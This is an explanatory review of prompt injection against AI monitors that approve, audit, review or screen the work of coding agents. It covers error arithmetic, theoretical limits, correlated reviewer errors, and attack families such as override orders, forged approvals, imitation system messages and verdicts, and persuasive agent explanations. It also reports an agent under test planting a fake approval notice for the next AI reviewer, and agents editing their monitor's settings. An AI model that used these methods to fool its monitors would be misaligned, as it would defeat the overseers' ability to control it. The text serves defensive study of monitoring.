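# Prompt injection against AI agents that monitor other agents: attack families, detection and resistance

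## What AI monitors do and how prompt injection reaches them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a task and produces text, which can include a tool call, a request for an action such as running a command or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result, called the tool's output, to what the model reads next. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes agents by this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The transcript is the record of the whole run: the user's messages, the agent's text, its tool calls and their outputs.

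An agent of this kind can delete a database as easily as it can correct a typo, so someone has to check its work. At first, users did this by approving each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and describes how people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

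Developers have therefore begun to use a second model, the monitor, to do the checking. It reads some or all of the transcript and returns a verdict: allow, block, or a score for how suspicious the run looks. But the monitor has to read text that somebody else wrote, and that writer may want a particular verdict.

### Four review jobs

A monitor's most direct job is to approve or block actions before they happen. The agent proposes a command, the monitor reads it and some of what led up to it, and the command runs only if the monitor allows it. The monitor has to answer quickly, and a wrong "allow" may be impossible to undo. Claude Code's approval classifier works this way. In August 2026, Anthropic extended it to every new session on several subscription plans, except where a user had set a different default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

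In auditing, the monitor reads the transcript of a finished run and may flag it for a person or another program to follow up. It cannot stop what the agent has already done, but it can consider the whole run, and a series of steps may look worse together than any of them does alone. Claude Code does this on a small scale when an agent starts a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the task. The classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions before the results return because, according to Anthropic, a subagent that was harmless when it started may have read something hostile halfway through.

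A monitor that reviews code receives a proposed change to a program (a pull request), usually with a description of its purpose, and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Anyone may submit a pull request to an open-source project, and accepted code then runs on other people's machines. Attackers have noticed that AI models now read these proposals. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, summarised a July 2026 incident in which an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute left a fake notice of approval on its own pull request, intended for the next AI agent to come along.

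Screening is the narrowest of the four jobs. The monitor reads one item, such as an email or a web page, and decides whether it may pass to a person or another model. Spam filtering is a familiar example. A screening monitor can also look for prompt injection, which makes it a detector. Screening monitors are exposed to injection because an outsider may have written every word of the item they judge.

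### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows the text's author instead of the operator. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. NIST uses the term only when the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as a system prompt where the developer explains what the application is for. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read, such as a web page or a file, without interacting with the model directly. The user may be innocent.

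Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Willison (2024) distinguishes jailbreaking, an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, from prompt injection, which requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his wording. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a widely used entry in a security organisation's list of risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and NIST classifies it as a direct attack by the user.

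Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but Willison's distinction is more useful for monitors. A jailbreak typically aims at output that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Developers don't train monitors to refuse to answer "allow", which is an ordinary answer and the correct one most of the time. A model's record of resisting jailbreaks therefore gives a buyer little evidence of how well it will resist attacks as a monitor.

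### Where the term came from

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an American AI safety company, privately sent OpenAI the earliest report in this history, about a weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the first email dealt with classification tasks, in which the model sorts text into categories. This is close to a monitor's work. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the weakness confidential until 22 September.

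By then, others had discovered the problem independently. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Riley Goodside with making it public in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave it the name still used, "prompt injection", although Willison later acknowledged that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had coined the phrase four months earlier.

The name refers to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text as if the programmer had written it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to his post that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with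 current designs.

The same post discusses the proposal to have a second model check for injections. Marco Buono had already supplied a counterexample, in which the injected text addressed first the translating model and then the detector. The detector reported that nothing was wrong. The idea of attacking the monitor therefore dates from about the time prompt injection was named. But this was a single example on a model that is now very old, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed today.

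Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form the following February in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could plant instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them, and demonstrated this against Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Their list of delivery routes includes emails processed by automated spam detection, so screening monitors were among the first named targets of indirect injection.

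### One run, and who wrote what

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in a program that handles dates. The agent runs the test, looks up the date library on the web, edits two files and submits the change. Depending on how the developer's company has configured it, a monitor might approve each command, screen the web page before the agent reads it, review the submitted code, or audit the transcript that evening.

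| Step | What the transcript gains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes her request | Her message | The developer, and the author of anything she pasted in |
| The agent runs the failing test | A command and an error message | The agent; the authors of the program and of any code it imports |
| The agent reads a web page | An address and the text of the page | The agent; an outsider |
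| The agent explains its plan | A paragraph of reasons | The agent |
| The agent edits two files | New code and comments | The agent, perhaps copying from the page |
| The agent submits the change | A description of the change | The agent |

The web page is the most obvious route for an outsider. It may look harmless to the developer, since Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to a human reader still affected the model. Imported code is a second route, because an outsider who maintains a package can put text in its files or error messages. The developer's own message can also carry injected instructions. Greshake and colleagues describe attacks that get a user to copy a snippet from a website and paste it into the prompt.

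The agent's text enters at every step after the first, which matters even if no outsider is involved. An agent that has gone beyond its instructions may write a persuasive account of why the developer would have agreed, and a monitor that reads it may accept it. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the transcript before its classifier reads it, to keep the agent from persuading the classifier. It also removes the tools' outputs, to keep out text written by outsiders.

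The two sources also mix. Suppose the web page tells the agent to copy a sentence into a code comment, and the agent does so. The monitor now finds the outsider's sentence in a file the agent edited, with nothing to show where it came from. The page's author can therefore still reach the monitor even if the company gives it only the submitted code.

For the monitor, almost all of this is indirect injection. The developer talks to the coding agent, and only the operator writes the monitor's instructions. Even if the developer were malicious and put a line meant for the monitor into her request, the monitor would receive it as part of the material under review. Untrusted content usually means web pages and documents, but for a monitor it includes the whole transcript.

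### What an attacker wants from a monitor

An attacker who targets an assistant usually wants it to take some action. Greshake and colleagues catalogue threats including stealing a user's data, spreading from one mailbox to the next and opening a way into other systems. Many of these depend on tools, and defences often start from that fact. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, argues that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of communicating with the outside, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

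That advice does not protect a monitor's verdict. Even a monitor with no tools, secrets or outside connections can give the attacker what they want by returning "allow", because other software acts on its answer. Suppose the author of the web page wants the developer's program to send its users' passwords to an outside server. Once the agent has written and submitted the necessary line, the attacker only needs the monitor to return "allow". An attacker needs even less influence over a monitor that returns a score. If the company blocks everything above 0.7, lowering a score from 0.8 to 0.6 is enough.

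In another respect the attacker's task is harder, because an attacker who writes a web page must first get the agent to write the harmful line and then get that line past the monitor. Anthropic emphasizes this in describing its own product, whose classifier never receives the text that misled the agent. The argument is good for attacks by outsiders but weaker when the agent itself is the source of the trouble, because then only the monitor has to be fooled.

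The text doesn't have to contain a command either. The fake approval notice in the British incident was just a false statement of a kind that a reviewer would normally want to consider. Some attackers may instead use text to make a monitor block harmless work, which can bring a company's agents to a halt. NIST classifies this as an attack on availability.

A successful attack on a monitor may also be hard to notice. When a monitor wrongly allows a change, the result is one more "allow" among thousands of correct ones, whereas an assistant tricked into forwarding a private file leaves an email in the outbox.

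### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose the developer's company tests its monitor on 100 runs like hers. The submitted change is harmful in 20 of them and harmless in the other 80. The monitor blocks 17 of the harmful changes and lets 3 through, so its false-negative rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. It also blocks 4 of the harmless changes, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that blocked everything would have a false-negative rate of zero but would also block every harmless change.

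Now an attacker adds injected text to the same 20 harmful changes, and the monitor lets 9 of them through. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, here 9 out of 20, or 45%. But the monitor had already missed 3 of the 20 without the attack. If those 3 are among the 9, the injected text changed 6 verdicts out of a possible 17, or 35%. Both figures are correct, but to judge the injection's effect, a reader needs the second, or at least the monitor's results without an attack.

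The reported success rate depends just as much on what counts as an attempt. Suppose agents read the hostile web page in 50 runs and obey it in 10, and the monitor then allows 4 of the 10 harmful changes. A vendor could truthfully report that the attack on the whole system succeeded in 4 of 50 runs (8%), while a critic could truthfully report that the monitor missed 4 of 10 harmful changes (40%).

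Test sets also tend to contain a much higher share of harmful items than ordinary work does. If the company's agents make 10,000 changes and 20 are harmful, a monitor with the original error rates will catch 17 of them and raise 499 false alarms. Whoever has to deal with those alarms may be tempted to make the monitor more lenient.

Finally, these rates are per attempt, and attackers can try again. Willison says that a filter that stops 99% of injections earns a failing grade in application security. The arithmetic supports this, at least where attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a monitor that blocks one version of a text will often block near copies. But an attacker who learns from each failure may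 do better than this calculation suggests.

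## Theoretical arguments about why monitors are exposed

Repeated attempts would matter much less if developers could build a monitor that never took instructions from the text it reviews. Developers can often do this with ordinary software, but so far not with language models, because of how the models receive their input.

### One sequence of tokens

The monitor that reviews the developer's submitted change has an instruction from its operator, roughly "decide whether this change does what the developer asked, and answer allow or block". The operator's software fetches the change and joins it to the instruction in one string, usually with markers to show where each part begins. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then updates the numbers at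 every position by mixing in numbers from earlier positions, a step called attention. Finally, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the verdict comes from those probabilities.

A model's embedding table has one entry for the word "allow", so the word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. The model also receives each token's position, and the first few hundred tokens usually come from the operator. Position therefore suggests who wrote a token but doesn't establish it, and it doesn't stop later text from affecting the monitor's verdict. The verdict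 has to depend on later text, because that text includes the submitted change the monitor is supposed to judge.

Developers add role labels, which mark text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train the model to give each role a different level of authority. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, so an outsider can type imitations, though the operator's software can look for these and remove them. A model that gives too little weight to the genuine labels is harder to fix.

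Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activations which role label surrounded a passage of web text. They put identical passages inside different labels so that the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The model apparently identified its reasoning by its style, and the labels had little effect.

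The probe measures confusion about the source of text only indirectly, but the models' behaviour is consistent with its readings. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. Rewording one class of attack to remove the imitated style but keep the argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. These tests were on chat models and agents, but monitors read transcripts full of text in the style of users, tools and models, so the weakness should concern their operators too.

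### Defining injection and measuring separation

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the attack into symbols. Let *f* be the model, sᵗ the operator's instruction and xᵗ the data it should process (the t stands for "target task"). The sign ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. Without an attack, the application returns

f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ).

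The attacker has a different task in mind, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. A method of attack, 𝒜, combines these with the original data to make compromised data x̃:

x̃ = 𝒜(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ).

The application now returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), and the injection succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the operator's. In Liu and colleagues' example, an employer's model answers yes or no about a résumé, and an applicant adds text to get a "yes". For a monitor, sᵗ is the review instruction, xᵗ is the submitted change, and the attacker's task may be just to print the word "allow".

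The definition assumes that the attacker can change the data but not sᵗ, which may not hold when the target is a monitor. A coding agent that edits files may be able to edit its monitor's settings file. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a case in which injected text leads an agent to change such a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. The operator can restore the assumption by preventing the agent from changing these settings.

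The definition also assumes an injected task, and the fake notice of approval in the British incident contained none. A monitor that believes such a notice is still doing the operator's task, but badly. Liu and colleagues presumably want to include this case, since they count a wrong spam verdict among the attacker's possible goals, but their definition fits it poorly.

A second formal account measures how well a model keeps instructions and data apart when nobody is attacking it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function of two texts, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, here meaning a short extra instruction, and put the probe first in the data and then in the instruction. The separation score is the average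 difference between the two results:

sep_p(g) = E₍s,d,x₎∼p 𝒟( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ).

Here p is the distribution the three texts are drawn from, E is the average over p, 𝒟 is a measure of the difference between two distributions, and + joins texts. A model that just joins its two inputs receives s + x + d both times, so its score is zero. A model that never acts on instructions in its data should score high.

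Nobody can compute a model's separation score exactly, because the set of possible outputs is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a distinctive answer, which they call a witness. One probe asks what a group of crows is called, and it is placed in a text whose mood the model should classify. The word "murder" then appears in the output only if the model has answered the question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It has kept instruction and data separate in 20 of 80 cases, so its empirical separation score is 25%.

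On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage. These results are too old to judge current models by, but they show that separation is a matter of degree and can depend heavily on how the operator words the prompt.

An assistant should ignore an instruction it finds in an email, but a monitor should notice it, because a hidden instruction is evidence of an attack. A high score for resisting injection therefore doesn't quite measure what a monitor needs. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared a Llama model with a version trained to resist injection. In one test with emails, neither model obeyed the injected instructions. But when asked to report suspicious content,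 the original flagged 90% of the injections and the trained version only 55%.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison originally hoped for a remedy like the parameterised query, which sends a database its command and the user's text separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. He says a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Detection, training and the marking of data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that developers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can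 always trick into using them.

The premise is right about the usual design, but "inherently" needs some qualification. Pant and colleagues try to turn the argument into a theorem. They show that training on finitely many examples cannot guarantee that a model will make the same decision for every rewording of the same content, which seems correct. Their further conclusion, that perfect prevention is impossible within such a model, does not follow. A model may behave correctly on wording it never met in training, and one that always answered "block" would make the same decision for every rewording. In their own small test, two models refused to comply with all five kinds of attack. Putting trusted and untrusted text in one sequence explains why a vendor cannot promise perfect resistance, but not how often a given monitor will fail. Pant and colleagues also list designs that their theorem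 does not cover, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text.

The comparison with SQL also understates the problem, at least for monitors. A parameterised query ensures that the database treats a surname as a surname, without checking that it is true. That is enough for a database, but a monitor has to judge whether what it reads is true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data may make an agent go wrong even if it follows no outside instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund which states that the head of department has approved it. There is no instruction here to separate from the data, and the right response depends on whether the head of department did approve the refund.

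They also prove a modest theorem about such cases. It concerns two situations that look identical to the monitor. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has forged it. The monitor must therefore allow the action with the same probability, q, in both. It wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − q and wrongly allows the forgery with probability q, so the two error rates always add up to one. For example, a monitor that accepts genuine approvals nine times in ten will also accept nine forgeries in ten. The theorem does not establish that such pairs must exist in practice. If the monitor's software can look up the approval in the company's own records, the two situations no longer look alike and the theorem does not apply.

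David C advises relying on safeguards made of ordinary software, and he endorses the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule works well for an assistant that reads email from strangers. Applied literally to a monitor that has read a stranger's web page, it would forbid the monitor from approving any change to the company's code, because the stranger has no right to approve one. The monitor could still block the change or refer it to a person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) has a similarly strict requirement. Its security proof holds only if the monitor starts denying a defined class of requests as soon as the agent reads untrusted content and continues until a new session begins. Companies use AI monitors largely because they want agents to keep working after reading a web page, so they are choosing to accept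 some of the risk that these rules would remove.

### A limit on what filters can recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that read prompts before a more powerful model does and try to reject the harmful ones. For any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

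The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. In the proof's version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n at each step, where n is the product of two large primes. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. Whoever chose the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help.

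The attacker uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted request looks like random digits, which a language model uses to choose among plausible next words. The attacker can therefore replace those digits with the encrypted request and have the model generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle finds nothing unusual.

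The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which is widely believed but unproven.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model and cannot inspect the model's internals.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to carry a hidden message.
- The target model does all this decoding. Ball and colleagues built it for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

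So the theorem rules out a low-compute filter that works for every possible model. It does not show what share of realistic attacks a filter will miss with an ordinary model. An approval monitor is also in a better position than the filter in the proof, because it reads the agent's proposed command after any decoding and can see, for example, that the command deletes a database. Another theorem in the paper covers output filters, including those with more computing time than the model, but the harm in that case depends on a hidden puzzle. The nearest practical case would be code whose harm no reader could find in the time available.

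The theorem also concerns harm that a filter cannot recognise, whereas an injection against a monitor typically aims to make it misjudge something it would otherwise have caught. An operator could avoid the main theorem by using a monitor as capable as the reviewed agent. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a trusted model could give it the original job. Their objection is fair if the operator distrusts the agent's model, but it is weaker if the operator is worried about what the agent has read, because a second copy of the same model that has not read the hostile page may still judge the command correctly.

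Some other impossibility results do not apply to monitors. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), for instance, covers defences that rewrite prompts and pass them on, and explicitly excludes systems that can reject an input, such as blocking monitors.

### What the monitor's job changes

All of this applies equally to any other application of a language model. A monitor's job makes it more exposed in some ways and less in others.

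A monitor must read suspect content. An operator can often keep an assistant away from untrusted websites, but a monitor that skipped suspicious material would be useless. A monitor may also share a base model with the agent it reviews, which makes text that misled the agent more likely than usual to mislead the monitor. The findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that a shared model may also lead the monitor to trust the agent's explanations too readily. If models recognise their own reasoning by its style, the agent would write in the style its monitor recognises without any attempt at deception. This is a conjecture that their experiments did not test.

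A monitor needs few tools or none, so it easily fits a pattern described in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, in which untrusted content goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools and answers questions put to it. The lack of tools limits what else an attacker can do with the monitor, but does not make it less likely to wrongly allow an action.

The narrow output helps a little more, because software can check that the monitor has returned a permitted verdict and block the action if it hasn't, which is called failing closed. An attacker who wants approval then gains nothing from an injection that merely confuses the monitor.

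The operator's largest advantage is probably control over what the monitor reads, because text that never reaches the monitor cannot influence it. Anthropic, for example, removes tool outputs and the agent's prose. But removing text also deprives the monitor of evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, one of which claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. Two detectors that saw only the emails did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart, which is unsurprising because the emails did not show what the user had authorised. In another of their experiments, agents carried out fewer out-of-scope requests when they could see earlier legitimate ones. The rate fell from 30% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 25% for GPT-5.4.

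The user's own messages are therefore the material worth keeping, and how much else the operator can remove depends on what the monitor reviews. A monitor that approves commands can often decide from the request and the command alone. A code reviewer has to read the code, and a monitor that screens email has to read the email, so neither can avoid the text an attacker is most likely to have written.

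### When two reviewers miss the same attacks

Adding a second monitor is an obvious response to all this, and its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts and that each monitor, working alone, misses 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, and 10 attacks pass both, or 1%. If their errors coincide, the second misses all 100, and 10% of the attacks pass, exactly as if the company had never bought it. In general,

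P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last term is the one to ask a vendor about. But independence also raises the false-alarm rate. If either monitor can block a change, and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes, the pair will block 9.75% of them when the errors are independent and 5% when they coincide.

Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, and that this overlap is substantially greater among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different type of model may not help much either.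 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automated judge err in many of the same places, so passing items from one to the other brings only small gains.

These studies measured errors that arose without an attacker. An attacker who looks for text that works on both monitors can increase the overlap. The nearest evidence comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who had an automated attacker revise emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message without authorisation. They then gave the most effective emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models, where they succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. If a second monitor failed on 63% of the attacks that got past the first, the pair in the example would miss 6.3% of all attacks, rather than the 1% expected if their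 failures were independent.

Those were assistants rather than monitors, and the emails relied on forged evidence that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that another class of attack, strings of tokens optimised against one model, often fails to transfer to other models. A monitor from a second developer may therefore protect well against such strings but rather poorly against a plausible lie. Giving one of the reviewers access to the records that could expose the lie would probably help more.

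## The main families of attack

Attacks on monitors fall into several families, including optimised strings and plausible lies. These rely on different weaknesses, so a countermeasure that works well against one may do nothing against another.

### Adapting a scheme for web attacks

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, based its March 2026 classification, *Fooling AI Agents*, on hostile text it had found on live web pages. The classification sorts attacks by the attacker's intent, such as destroying data or promoting a fraudulent shop, and by payload engineering, which covers how attackers deliver the text and how they word it to make the model obey. Unit 42 calls the wording methods "jailbreak methods", a looser use of "jailbreak" than Willison's.

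Unit 42 grades severity by intent alone, because defenders know little about which techniques succeed. Its grades need changing for monitors. Unit 42 gives a low grade to text that makes a model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but if a monitor produces such output and the software around it treats anything other than "block" as permission, the attacker's item is approved. An operator would do better to distinguish three intents: getting a harmful item past the monitor, getting a harmless item blocked, and preventing any valid verdict. In Unit 42's data, irrelevant output was the most common intent, at 28.6%, and getting harmful content past an AI moderator made up 9.5%.

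The other axis needs finer divisions. Unit 42 put 85.2% of the wording methods it found under social engineering, a category that includes even a bare order to drop the current task and repeat one word millions of times. A defender would handle that order quite differently from a forged approval. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort attacks into six classes by what the attacker changes to make the model comply: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason for obeying it, the situation it describes, or the form of answer it demands. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. Their scheme deliberately leaves out where the text came from and how the attacker found it. The families below include both because they affect what an operator can do; for example, an operator may be able to remove one source of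 text.

Many attacks belong to more than one family. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the median template fell into two of their six classes. They also labelled 4,000 templates from a contest in which people could revise their attacks against a defended email assistant. Imitation of trusted formats appeared in 76% of the contest templates and 35% of the benchmark templates. Disguised wording appeared in 69% and 5%, respectively. A good score on an ordinary benchmark may therefore give a buyer little evidence of resistance to the attacks that determined people prefer. The popularity of these techniques doesn't show that they work, since only about 2% of the distinct entries in that contest and a similar one achieved their aim.

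### Commands that claim to replace the monitor's instructions

In the simplest attack, the submitted change includes a direct order for the monitor to disregard its earlier instructions and return a particular verdict. The attack relies on the fact that models are trained to follow instructions and only weakly separate them from data.

An outsider can put an order anywhere the monitor reads, so all four review jobs are exposed, screening most of all. But this family is also the easiest to notice, because text such as the documentation for a date library would not normally address an AI reviewer. Legitimate text sometimes does address AI agents. Unit 42's article begins with a notice asking them not to follow the examples in it, and a detector that flagged every sentence addressed to an AI would flag that notice too.

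Developers can train models to give less authority to instructions in untrusted text, and operators can add detectors for such instructions. The monitor can also treat any such instruction as evidence of an attack.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) distinguishes attacks by whoever wrote the reviewed content from attacks on the judge's template. Access control is the remedy when an attacker can edit the template, just as it is when an agent can edit its monitor's settings.

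### False claims and the comparison with phishing

A more careful attacker gives the monitor a false reason for the verdict instead of an order. The attacker may pose as someone in authority, warn that delay would be harmful, or claim that a responsible person has already approved the item. In the running example, the hostile web page might lead the agent to add a code comment stating that the company's security team has reviewed the new connection to an outside server.

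This family resembles phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted organisation to obtain a password or a payment. Phishing is a form of social engineering, the use of deception to get people to reveal information or grant access. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), social engineering was the second most common pattern in the data breaches covered by Verizon's 2025 report, at 17%. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) lists authority, urgency, commitment and social proof as the psychological principles behind it. Commitment is the wish to act consistently with earlier agreements, and social proof is the tendency to do what others seem to have done. The fake notice of approval in the British incident was an attempt to use social proof on a machine.

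OpenAI defines prompt injection as social engineering specific to conversational AI. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple orders. One example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that presented the theft of an employee's details as routine office work and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI adds that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

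OpenAI also compared prompt injection to phishing when explaining why the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, called the comparison misleading because phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) similarly attributes the failures of web agents to structural flaws rather than psychological weaknesses.

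The objection is right about orders, since no competent accountant pays an invoice merely because a sentence in it tells her to. It is much weaker for false claims. A human reviewer who cannot look up whether the security team approved the change can't tell a genuine approval from a forgery any better than the monitor can. The practical lesson of phishing, to limit what one deceived employee can do, also holds. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-service worker whose software caps the refunds they can issue.

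However, the comparison doesn't reliably predict which lies will work on a model. *AgentPhishing* (2026) found that AI email agents were slightly less likely to miss phishing emails that openly appealed to authority or urgency. The correlations with a missed detection were −0.15 and −0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers rewrote their attack emails to rely on authority and urgency, the agents detected all of them and complied with none. The agents seemed to have more trouble with requests presented as a continuation of existing work. But *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists authority among seven techniques that can bias LLM judges, along with flattery and appeals to pity. The two findings are compatible, since citing an expert is less suspicious in an essay than in an email from a stranger.

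Genuine approvals can mislead a monitor too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An attacker who forges an approval therefore exploits a mistake the monitor already makes when there is no attack.

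False claims mainly threaten command approval and code review, where the verdict depends on who authorised what. The text itself may not reveal that a claim is false, but evidence elsewhere does, such as the absence of the claimed approval from the company's records. The countermeasure is to have software check those records and to ignore approvals that appear only in the reviewed material. Checking the sender's identity is not enough, because an attacker inside an organisation can send the same text from an address the system trusts, as Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context*.

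### Text that imitates system messages, tests and verdicts

An attacker can also make a false claim through the format of the text, by making it look like a message from the operator's software, a tool's output, a notice that the run is only a test, or a verdict that the monitor has already given. Damianakis and Psounis call a false claim of authority social engineering when it is made in ordinary prose and structural spoofing when it is made with labels or tags. The distinction is useful because software can often deal with the labels and tags.

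Imitation verdicts exploit models' tendency to judge who wrote a passage by its style, which Ye and colleagues measured. They may also exploit models' tendency to continue a text in the pattern already set. Test notices are hard to handle because real programs contain test files with fake passwords and harmless imitations of attacks, and a monitor that blocked all of them would be useless to a programmer.

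Auditing is probably the job most exposed to imitation, because a transcript legitimately contains system messages, tool outputs and sometimes earlier verdicts, so a fake one doesn't stand out. The attack leaves a label or verdict where only the operator's software should write one. The operator can remove imitation labels before the monitor reads the material, mark the origin of each part, and store genuine verdicts in a separate log. If the imitation is plain prose, removing labels doesn't help, and the operator has to treat it like any other false claim.

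### Persuasive explanations from the reviewed agent

The misleading text may also come from the reviewed agent itself. In the running example, the agent might explain that it needs the new connection to check dates against a live service, and that the developer implicitly agreed to this when she asked for a fix. The agent may have misjudged what she wanted, but if the monitor accepts the explanation instead of examining the action, the result is the same as if the agent had intended to deceive it.

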